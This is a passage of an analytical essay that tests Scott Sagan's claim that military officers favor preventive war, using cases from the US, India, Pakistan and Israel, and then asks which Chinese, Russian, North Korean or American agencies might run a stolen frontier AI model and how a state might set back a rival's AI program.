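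Pakistan in the 1960s comes closer to what Sagan fears, since officers controlled the government. In the fall of 1962, while India was fighting China, senior officers urged President Ayub Khan to attack India. He refused, although he was a general who had taken power in a coup. In 1965 his government did go to war, trying to conquer Kashmir before India completed an expected military build-up. Sagan calls this a preventive war, and its timing supports him. But Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the civilian foreign minister, was one of its keenest advocates. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so the case shows officers accepting "better now than later" in a conventional war with limited aims.

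Sagan finds his clearest later examples of officers favoring preventive war in India, even though civilian control has been much firmer there than in Pakistan. In the early 1980s, senior Indian officers recommended an attack on Kahuta, the site of Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi considered their plans and rejected them. Sagan argues that officers still favored an attack after her decision, and that this preference reappeared in a more dangerous form.

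Late in 1986 the Indian army began Brasstacks, an exercise near the Pakistani border with an estimated 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks, some of them carrying live ammunition. Pakistan feared an invasion and put its own forces on alert. India then moved troops closer to the border, and the two governments needed emergency diplomacy to ease the tension. A senior associate of the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, said Sundarji had designed the exercise to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear program. P. N. Hoon, the general in charge of India's western army, later wrote that Brasstacks was a plan for war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know about it.

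If this is true, it is the most alarming case on the list, because an officer who could not get approval for a preventive war tried to create the conditions for one. The evidence is two retrospective accounts, one in a memoir whose author had a grudge. Devin Hagerty, a scholar of South Asian security, argues instead that India held a normal exercise and each side mistook the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack. Sagan replies that this does not explain why the Indian military gave incomplete notice of the exercise and did not use the hotline to explain itself when Pakistan asked.

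In January 1987, thinking that Pakistan might start a war, Gandhi met with Sundarji and a few senior officials and also considered attacking first. The attack would have been preemptive, but its targets would have included Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Sundarji said India could protect its cities from retaliation, but could not explain how when asked. A Defense Ministry adviser argued that the two countries had already fought their last war and had too much to lose from another, and his view prevailed.

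### Israel, Iraq and Iran

Israel has carried out several preventive strikes on nuclear sites, and its generals and intelligence chiefs have often disagreed about them. Before Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, supported Prime Minister Menachem Begin's wish to attack. The heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, opposed it.

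Israel's dispute over whether to strike Iran, which ran from 2010 to 2012, counts against Sagan's argument. The television program *Uvda* reported in November 2012 that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defense Minister Ehud Barak had ordered the military in 2010 to prepare for a possible strike on short notice, and that the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, resisted. After leaving office, Dagan called an attack on Iran the stupidest idea he had heard. Yuval Diskin, a former head of the domestic security service, publicly attacked the two politicians' judgment in 2012. Barak said Ashkenazi had told them the military did not yet have the capability. Whichever account is right, the political leaders were keener on a preventive strike than the people who would have carried it out. Barak was also a former chief of staff, so his career, like Eisenhower's,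 does not predict his position.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a preventive war by the definition used here, although the Bush administration called its policy preemption. The main advocates were civilians, especially Vice President Dick Cheney and the Pentagon's two top officials, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz. The Washington Post reported in July 2002 that many senior officers preferred to keep containing Saddam Hussein. In February 2003 the Army chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, and Wolfowitz dismissed the estimate as "wildly off the mark". Shinseki was considering the postwar problems that officers supposedly leave to politicians, perhaps because the Army would have to garrison Iraq. But General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, planned the capture of Baghdad in far more detail than the aftermath,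 as Sagan would have predicted.

By June 2025 the Israeli military had come to support attacking Iran. When Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that the country had reached a point of no return and could not wait for another time to act. Netanyahu had wanted such an attack for years, so he and Zamir had no obvious disagreement. In Washington, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had testified in March that the intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a weapon. President Trump said in June that she was wrong, and American bombers joined the attack on June 22. On Politico's account that month, both the generals and the civilians disagreed among themselves. It reported that General Erik Kurilla, the American commander for the Middle East, was getting the additional forces he wanted despite the reservations of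 both the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's civilian policy chief.

Yagil Levy, an Israeli scholar and not the Levy who wrote *Preventive War*, explains cases like Iraq by arguing in *A Controlled but not Restrained Military* (2011) that strong civilian control can encourage militarism, and that an effectively controlled military may still not be restrained. *How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force* argues that civilian control can give a war legitimacy, since the public may accept it more readily when civilians are clearly in charge. This happens only if the civilian political culture already has a militaristic streak and an outside event activates it, as seems to have happened in the United States after September 11, 2001. If Levy is right, civilian control checks the officers' preferences but not the civilians' own.

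### What the systematic studies measure

Case studies can mislead because scholars choose the cases. Several researchers have therefore compared officers and civilians more systematically, but none of the studies below separates preventive war from other uses of force.

Richard Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) examines the advice American presidents received about intervention and escalation. Betts found that military chiefs were not consistently more eager than civilians to intervene, but once the country was fighting, they tended to want more force and fewer restrictions. Their advice against intervening also carried more weight than their advice in favor. This supports Waltz on the point that Sagan conceded.

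Betts studied officers under civilian control. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, asked whether officers would be as cautious without it. Many scholars attribute soldiers' reluctance to recommend force to their experience of combat, but it might instead come from civilian oversight, since civilians can punish officers for a failed use of force. Sechser found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than those under civilian control. This supports Sagan's broader argument that the American experience is a poor guide to countries where officers govern.

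It is less clear why military governments start more conflicts. Officers may seize power more often in countries that already have dangerous neighbors. If so, the danger would explain both military rule and the conflicts. Officers who stage coups may also differ from other officers.

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks tried to separate the effect of military rule from that of dictatorship. She sorted authoritarian governments by whether civilians or officers made up the ruling elite and whether that elite could restrain the leader, then compared how often they started militarized disputes between 1946 and 1999. Civilian regimes with a strong elite were no more belligerent than democracies. Military juntas were more belligerent than those civilian regimes, as were dictatorships in which one person held unchecked power, whether that person was an officer or a civilian.

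For individual leaders, combat seems to matter as well as service. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) assembled the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 and found that the leaders most likely to start disputes and wars had served in the military without seeing combat, or had been rebels. Military training alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because combat veterans were trained too. Whether military experience shapes the behavior of political elites more generally remains a central puzzle, according to *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025).

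Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver (2002) found a similar split in American history from 1816 to 1992. The United States was less likely to start a dispute when more veterans served in the cabinet and Congress, but it used more force in the disputes it did start. As with Betts's chiefs, military experience seems to go with reluctance to start a conflict and a preference for fighting it thoroughly. These two tendencies conflict in the case of preventive war, and the study does not show which would be stronger.

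*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the mechanism Sagan describes. It covers 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and uses machine learning to estimate how hawkish each participant was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, whatever the president's own leanings. So biased advisers can affect policy even when a civilian makes the decision. But the study treats hawkishness as a trait of individuals, whether they are military or civilian.

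The cross-national findings are mixed, according to *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026). Even consistent findings would be weak evidence about preventive war, because scholars often count militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Suppose civilian governments start 100 disputes, 5 of which are preventive wars. If military governments in the same position started three times as many preventive wars but were otherwise identical, they would start 110 disputes. A researcher could easily miss a difference that small, and a large difference could come entirely from border skirmishes.

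### How much of the claim survives

The American record of 1945 to 1954 supports the narrow claim well, at least for the Air Force. Documents from the period show officers recommending or leaning toward preventive war after civilian leaders had rejected it. The civilians objected for roughly the reasons that officers undervalue, according to Sagan's theory. A general rule is much harder to establish.

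In a rough count of the episodes above, officers were clearly keener to attack than political leaders in six: the United States under Truman and again under Eisenhower, the Soviet Union in 1969, Pakistan in 1962, and India in the early 1980s and in 1986–87. Political leaders were keener in three: American policy toward China under Kennedy and Johnson, Israel in 2010–12, and Iraq in 2003. Pakistan in 1965, Osirak and the 2025 attack on Iran are too mixed to assign. If each side were equally likely to be keener, officers would lead in at least six of nine cases about 25 percent of the time (130/512). Sagan selected the six himself and some of the evidence for them is second-hand, so even this weak result probably overstates the support for his claim. But nine cases are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

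In several cases, both for and against war, officers seem to have judged a preventive war by whether it would work as a military operation, as Sagan's point about purely military logic predicts. The American chiefs thought the odds against the Soviet Union were good in 1954 and said so, and LeMay thought the odds against China were poor in 1963. If Barak's account is right, Ashkenazi's objection in 2010 was also about capability. Purely military logic favors war when a strike looks easy and the costs fall outside the military's responsibility, as they did for a bomber force that would not have to run an occupation. Dagan fits this pattern less well, because he worried about the wider war that would follow.

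The hardest problem is that governments have rarely fought preventive wars, so there is little evidence on whether officers' advice causes them. Of the cases above, only Pakistan in 1965, Osirak, Iraq and Iran in 2025 ended in a preventive attack, and officers did not clearly push reluctant civilians into any of them. Sagan argues that the officers' logic might have prevailed in the United States without Truman's and Eisenhower's objections, but he does not claim that the country came close to attacking the Soviet Union. Testing his argument would require several governments run by officers, each facing a rival about to acquire a decisive weapon. Pakistan is the nearest example, but India tested a nuclear device in 1974, before Pakistan had one, so Pakistan's officers never had a nuclear advantage to lose.

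## Which agencies would run a stolen frontier model

Sagan wrote about armed services, but a stolen frontier model might never reach the military. Intelligence officers could steal it, a company or state laboratory could run it, and the armed forces could be one user among several. The more of this work people outside the military do, the less we can infer from what generals have recommended.

### What thieves have taken so far

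As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. A few cases come close. In early 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta shared them with selected researchers, but stronger models already existed. The same year a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work but, according to the New York Times, not into the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centers.

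The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A developer that discovered one would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service might not want to reveal how it knew. But American officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and they would probably have mentioned stolen weights if they had been ready to prove a theft.

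Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The stronger model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The copier ends up with different weights that imitate the original on the kinds of questions the copier asked. To do this, the copier must already have a decent model, skilled staff and plenty of chips.

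According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo making a similar accusation against mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

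The most detailed accusation came in September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarizes it. The agencies named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over pools of premium accounts. The agencies thought the Chinese government likely knew about the copying, but did not say it had ordered it.

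It is hard to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and judged distillation's role important but not decisive. A few billion tokens would be well under a tenth of one percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, but examples of step-by-step reasoning can be worth far more than ordinary text.

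The advisory shows that the users of copied capabilities in China are mainly companies. Military researchers are involved on a smaller scale. Cheung describes members of a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into small models that summarize computer code. GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper came out, partly because such papers appear a year or two after the work. Several of Cheung's footnotes seem to belong to other papers, so the details of any one project need some caution.

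Stealing a model's weights would have a clear advantage over distilling it. The agencies advised developers to vary their models' answers and to switch suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them. Developers cannot do either to a thief who runs the model on his own machines. If developers get better at stopping distillation, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

### Who could steal a model, and who could run it

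Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with, for example, a trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up a terabyte. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 11 to hold one copy. An intelligence service could keep enough chips for a few copies in its own building and tell nobody. Running 10,000 copies would take at least 110,000 chips, which few organizations own. A service that wanted to use the model at scale would therefore have to share its secret with whoever owns the data centers.

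The table gives a rough judgment of the likely holders, based on public evidence.

| Possible holder | Ability to steal | Computing power | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of State Security | strong, partly through contractors | not publicly known | Party leadership; formally the State Council |
| PLA Cyberspace Force | strong | not publicly known | Central Military Commission |
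| Chinese AI companies | shown for distillation, not for weights | probably the most in China | owners and regulators, with the Party above both |
| Russia's SVR, FSB and GRU | strong | small | the president; the GRU through the General Staff |
| North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau | strong | very small | Kim Jong Un |
| NSA and US Cyber Command | strong | large, with laboratories and commercial clouds | the defense secretary; Congress oversees both |

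The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, buys some of its hacking from private contractors, who may also work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group that the FBI calls QTFY, whose web domains the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group, whose targets included NASA and the US Senate, worked for a company in Nanjing. According to the department, that company's clients included both the ministry and the PLA. Contractors like this could sell a stolen model to either customer. Lee also cites a Taiwanese security firm, TeamT5, which found that state-affiliated Chinese hackers had more than doubled their attacks after starting to use DeepSeek and other open models built by companies.

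The PLA reorganized its information forces in April 2024. Its Cyberspace Force now handles network operations, and a separate Information Support Force runs the military's networks and data. The Cyberspace Force would be more likely to steal a model, while the Information Support Force seems a more natural place to run one for the rest of the PLA. Both answer to the Central Military Commission, which is chaired by Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader. Xi also heads the commission that coordinates national security, so he oversees both the ministry and the PLA, but they have separate chains of command below him. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats China as a single decision-maker and calls this a somewhat accurate model. It may be good enough for predicting how China would answer an American threat, but it is less useful for predicting who would be in charge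 of a stolen model.

Chinese companies own many of the chips, but China as a whole is short of them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, but the best Chinese models are only roughly six months behind the American ones. Delaney notes that this shortage might keep China from competing even if it had the same models. State laboratories such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have researchers who could study stolen weights. There is no good public evidence on how many advanced chips the ministry or the PLA controls directly, which is probably the most important gap in the evidence on China.

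If the state wanted a company to run a stolen model, the company could hardly refuse, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to cooperate with intelligence work. Companies also respond to official wishes before they become rules. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities in the fall of 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce had only proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Changing a product for export is a much smaller concession than handing over a data center, though, and we can infer little from it about how closely officials would supervise a model that a company ran for them.

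Russia has skilled hackers but little hardware for running a stolen model. Microsoft disclosed in 2024 that hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read its executives' email and then reached some of its source code. But sanctions have made advanced chips hard for Russia to buy, and the largest AI systems there probably belong to Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the technology company Yandex. A Russian intelligence service could use a stolen model for its own hackers and analysts but would need one of these companies for anything bigger.

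North Korea may be able to steal a frontier model but would have trouble running it. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and North Koreans with false identities have found remote jobs at American companies, which could give them inside access. But the country has almost no advanced chips, so it would have to rent them abroad under a false name, and the provider might notice. Its leaders might find it simpler to sell the weights.

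### The United States as a holder

American agencies do not have to steal American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Until recently, American agencies had little reason to steal Chinese models either, since anyone could download the best ones. That may be changing because, according to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model.

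If the United States stole a foreign model, the NSA or Cyber Command, which share a chief, would probably do it. Congressional committees oversee both agencies, and a special court reviews some NSA surveillance, so they face more outside supervision than their counterparts in China, Russia or North Korea. They can still face demands for personal loyalty. President Trump fired their chief, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 after the activist Laura Loomer urged Trump to remove officials she considered disloyal.

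In October 2026 Trump put another intelligence official, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members: the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. None is a serving officer. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force is not a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

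Those 120 days run until about February 1, 2027, so by December 2026 Clayton's task force had few public results. Its clearest consequence is a second task force, which the Justice Department announced on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that this group is to be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's. Its job includes coordinating prosecutions and protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states. Neither task force has a publicly stated role in running a foreign model.

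Clayton is a career lawyer who became intelligence director only in August 2026, so his views are weak evidence of what intelligence officers believe. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which resembles the "better now than later" argument, but he was talking about building AI, not attacking a rival.

### The Soviet bomb under Beria

The closest historical parallel is the Soviet atomic project, where a security chief ran a program based partly on stolen designs. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the project under a committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Beria gave up his police ministry a few months later but kept control of the bomb project. Boris Vannikov, who had run the munitions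 industry, managed the daily work, the physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the science, and the army had little say.

Beria's project tested the first Soviet bomb on August 29, 1949, when the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved one to two years. He argues that the supply of uranium set the pace more than anything else. Chips are the counterpart for a stolen model. Beria could increase the uranium supply by sending prisoners to dig mines and build plants, and by ordering any ministry to deliver what he needed. A Chinese or Russian intelligence chief with a stolen model would need similar power over companies and their data centers.

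Beria feared failure, so the Soviet leaders chose to copy the American bomb, which was known to work, and left their physicists' own lighter and more powerful design until 1951. Beria also suspected that the stolen information might be a trap. Kurchatov used it to guide his colleagues, usually without telling them where it came from, and they checked the measurements and calculations themselves, so they understood the bomb by the time they had one. Someone who steals model weights can have a working model without doing these checks.

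Secrecy worked well against foreigners. Scientists lived in closed towns that did not appear on maps, and Beria had his own representatives in the institutes. Stalin did not announce the 1949 test, and the world learned of it from President Truman after American aircraft collected radioactive debris. At home, secrecy and police control made it harder to object. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa asked to leave the project and was lucky to lose only his posts.

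The rush to produce plutonium exposed workers to dangerous levels of radiation. At the first Soviet plutonium reactor, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, the average dose in 1949 was over 90 rem, compared with a modern international limit that averages 2 rem a year. Early that year, corroded tubes forced a shutdown. Discarding the uranium fuel would have been safer, but managers had too little of it, so workers pulled out about 39,000 pieces for reuse. Kurchatov helped sort them and received a large dose. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, and for years nobody warned the villagers downstream.

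Holloway repeats a story, which he thinks may well be apocryphal, that when the Soviet bomb worked, Beria gave the highest honors to the people he would have shot if it had failed, and lesser ones to those he would have sent to prison. The story fits a project in which everyone knew what the boss would count as success, and that it did not include limiting radiation doses.

The security police were probably less responsible for this than it seems. Plutonium workers in the wartime American project, which the US Army ran, received far smaller doses, but the Soviet Union also differed in being a dictatorship that had just lost more than 20 million people and feared an American attack. One case is not enough to separate the effect of the police from that of Stalin. It is also weak evidence about preventive war, since the Soviet Union was the weaker side in the transition period and had strong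 reason to avoid one.

The clearest lesson of the Soviet bomb project is that supervision can fail when it depends on one person. Beria answered to Stalin personally, and when Stalin died in March 1953, nobody else had the knowledge or authority to supervise Beria. After Beria's arrest that June, his rivals accused him of having approved the first hydrogen bomb test without consulting them. They were not neutral witnesses, since they wanted him dead, but the accusation was plausible because so few people had been allowed to know what the project was doing.

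### Loyal officers and inward-looking armies

Sagan expected armies in many new nuclear states to be "inward-looking", meaning more concerned with domestic stability and politics than with foreign threats. Officers who govern spend their time on politics, and civilian rulers who fear a coup promote officers for personal loyalty instead of competence. In both cases, he argued, the military gets worse at fighting and at managing a deterrent.

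The PLA resembles the second kind. It belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, and commanders share authority with political commissars who represent the Party. In a RAND (2025) analysis, Timothy Heath argues that the PLA has historically put the Party's political goals ahead of combat readiness and that even its modernization is mainly meant to keep the Party in power. In *China's National Security* (2025), Heath adds that the PLA now mostly supports civilian-led efforts coordinated by the National Security Commission, and that Chinese leaders see Taiwan as primarily a political problem. American officials take the PLA's preparations for war more seriously, and have said that Xi told it to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027.

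Xi's purges fit Heath's account, at least on loyalty. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. By January 2026, when investigators turned to its senior general, Zhang Youxia, only Xi and one other member remained in good standing. Official statements mentioned corruption, but also damage to Xi's authority over the armed forces. The purges might also reflect concern about readiness, since corrupt officers buy bad equipment.

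In one respect, Party control should make Sagan's prediction less likely to come true. An officer who knows that Xi can end his career has little reason to lobby for a preventive war that Xi does not want. Some public calls for attack still occur. Kirchberger discusses a 2018 speech in which Major General Luo Yuan seemed to urge attacking American aircraft carriers to shock the United States into retreat. She describes this as preemptive, though no American attack was imminent. Luo was retired and known for such talk, so the speech is weak evidence of what serving commanders advise in private, and there is hardly any public evidence on that.

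But Party control differs somewhat from the civilian control Sagan had in mind. He wanted checks and balances, which require people outside the armed forces who know enough to challenge an officer's plan. The Party is good at finding out whether a general is loyal but has fewer ways to check his technical claims, and a general who has watched his colleagues disappear has good reason not to volunteer bad news.

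Loyal forces also may not follow their government's doctrine. Sagan's example is Iran, where both the army and the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force created to protect the Islamic government, practiced using chemical weapons offensively even though the central government's doctrine seemed more defensive.

### Which of the five reasons carry over

Sagan's reasons for expecting officers to favor preventive war apply quite differently to the four kinds of organization that might hold a stolen model.

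| Sagan's reason | Military cyber force | Intelligence service | State laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that war is inevitable | probably | sometimes | little reason to expect it | little reason to expect it |
| Purely military goals | yes | partly | no | no |
| Preference for offensive, decisive operations | yes | for covert operations | no | no |
| Planning one step at a time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
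| Focus on a narrow job | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Military cyber forces are closest to what Sagan described. Their officers go through the same academies and promotion boards as other officers, and military commanders set their goals. But many are technicians who spend their days inside foreign networks and may never have wanted to lead troops. No study seems to have compared their views on war with those of pilots or infantry officers, so the "probably" in the table is based on the training they share.

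Open war can destroy years of an intelligence service's work, because the enemy changes its systems and arrests the service's agents. This gives the service a reason to avoid war that an army lacks. Intelligence chiefs have sometimes opposed attacks that politicians wanted, as in the Israeli disputes over Osirak and Iran. The CIA's analysts were also more doubtful than the Joint Chiefs that bombing North Vietnam would break its will to fight.

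Other cases point the other way. In 1979 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was among the main advocates of sending troops to Afghanistan, while Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, objected. In the 1981 operation RYaN, Andropov ordered KGB officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear first strike. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, they reported signs they did not believe in, because Moscow expected them. This is close to Van Evera's "blowback", except that the KGB was convincing its own leaders rather than the public.

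Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows both tendencies. The Washington Post reported that the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor, had led the Kremlin to expect a quick collapse in Kyiv. But three days before the invasion, the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, suggested on television that the West might get one last chance to negotiate. Putin then pressed him to speak plainly.

A person's job within an agency may predict their attitude toward using force better than the type of agency does. Analysts assess what will happen, while operations officers plan actions and want to see them carried out. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, kept the agency's own analysts out of planning the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which failed within three days. Bissell was an economist by training, but he had the preference for taking the initiative that Sagan attributes to military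 officers. There is very little public evidence on what analysts or operations officers at China's Ministry of State Security think about using force.

Laboratory scientists have their own interests, but these mostly concern building things. In 1957 the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller told Eisenhower that their laboratory could develop "clean" hydrogen bombs with little fallout if testing continued, which gave him a reason to hesitate over a test ban. Their advice was self-interested, as organization theory predicts, but it had nothing to do with attacking anyone. Scientists with a stolen model would probably want to improve it and get more chips, and might underrate the reasons to stop.

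Companies have the least reason to want a war, since it would cut them off from customers and foreign chips. Their narrow goals are revenue, test scores and release dates. A company that ran a stolen model for the state would also want to keep its most powerful customer satisfied, and it is unclear whether this would make it more careful or less.

The two reasons that apply everywhere, planning one step at a time and sticking to a narrow job, become stronger when several organizations share the work. Suppose a contractor steals a model for the Ministry of State Security, Alibaba runs it, and the PLA uses it to plan operations. The contractor's job ends when it delivers the files. Alibaba's engineers keep the servers running but don't see what the officers ask, and the officers who read the answers don't know how the model fails. Each organization could do its part well, and still nobody below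 Xi would be responsible for considering what the whole arrangement might lead to.

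## Preventive action against a rival's AI program

American air staff planning to stop China's nuclear weapons program in 1963 could work from a list of buildings, even if the list was partly wrong. Planners trying to stop a rival's AI program would first have to decide what to target, because the program depends on chips, electricity, skilled people and model weights, and an attack that destroys one may leave the others intact.

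Preventive action here means anything a state does to set back a rival's program before the rival grows stronger. It includes preventive war and milder steps such as secretly corrupting the rival's software.

### What an attack could destroy

| Action | What it could destroy | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tampering with code, data or a training run | weeks or months of training | chips, staff, clean backups |
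| Cyberattack on power or cooling | days of computing, perhaps some equipment | most chips, weights, staff |
| Physical attack on substations or power plants | months of computing or more | chips, weights, staff |
| Missile strike on data centers | chips | weights stored elsewhere, most staff |
| Strike on chip factories | future chips | every chip already installed |

Secret tampering is inexpensive and may never lead to a fight. Stuxnet, malicious code that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, partly by making the damage look like faulty equipment. An attacker could similarly introduce small errors into a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly and the developer blames its own methods. But developers save copies of a model during training, so once they notice the tampering, they lose only the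 work done since the last clean copy.

Cyberattacks on power supplies have so far caused short interruptions. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and the utilities restored power within hours. Blowing up a substation does more lasting damage, because a large replacement transformer can take years to arrive.

A missile strike on data centers would do the most harm to a rival's AI program, since chips are hard to replace. Such a strike would hurt China more than the United States, because China is already short of chips and American export controls limit what it can buy.

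Even this would probably not destroy the weights. A government that lost every large data center could still run some copies on its remaining chips, so Waltz's objection that a preventive strike must be repeated applies strongly. The Allies met this problem in trying to stop German nuclear research during the Second World War. Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment at the Vemork plant in February 1943, but production resumed within months. American bombers attacked the plant that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany the following February.

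AI could make the quieter methods more effective. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of their strategic promise, and that a shortage of human experts has been their main limit. AI models that can do expert work would ease that shortage. If he is right, a government with a strong model, stolen or not, could sabotage more of its rival's program at once.

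An intelligence service or cyber force could tamper with a rival's training run while only a few people knew about it, whereas a missile strike would involve the armed forces and almost certainly the head of government. Outsiders are therefore least likely to question the milder actions beforehand.

### When leaders would attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) gives the most systematic account of when a government might launch a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash work at RAND, an American research institute that advises the government on defense. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They ask what continued rapid progress would mean for peace, without trying to settle whether AGI is coming.

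They use four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes from the paper:

1. What the expected shift in the balance of power looks like.
2. How well the available kinds of preventive action would work.
3. What they would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger, as well as war.

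These variables fit the earlier cost comparison fairly closely. The shift in power determines how bad a later war would be, the cost of acting is the cost of war now, and the sense of inevitability is q. Including excessive demands accounts for Fearon's point that waiting can lead to a worse peace. The comparison leaves out the attack's effectiveness because it assumes that a strike now removes the danger later.

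For AGI, the first variable depends mostly on speed. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up and little reason to attack. If AI systems start improving their successors quickly, and the leading state can turn this into military power, the laggard may expect a permanent disadvantage. Burdette and Demelash think the pressure for preventive action is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages that last for whoever develops it first.

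How well preventive action works, and what it takes to carry out, depend partly on how the rival builds its AI program. A program that relies on a few huge data centers is an easier target than one spread over many protected sites, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersal and hardening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy centered on this kind of resilience, as an alternative to winning the AI race or slowing it.

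After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low. For a leader to attack, several beliefs have to hold together. The leader must think that the rival's AGI would shift power decisively and irreversibly, that the rival would use it to destroy the leader's country, that force can prevent this, and that the attack will not itself start a general war. If each belief had a 30 percent chance of being held and they were unrelated, all four would occur together less than 1 percent of the time. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

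Within a military staff, however, the beliefs would be correlated, because Sagan's reasons incline an officer toward several of them at once. This makes Burdette and Demelash's low estimate less reassuring for a state whose leaders get their advice mainly from such a staff. Their estimate also concerns war, and secret sabotage could be much more common.

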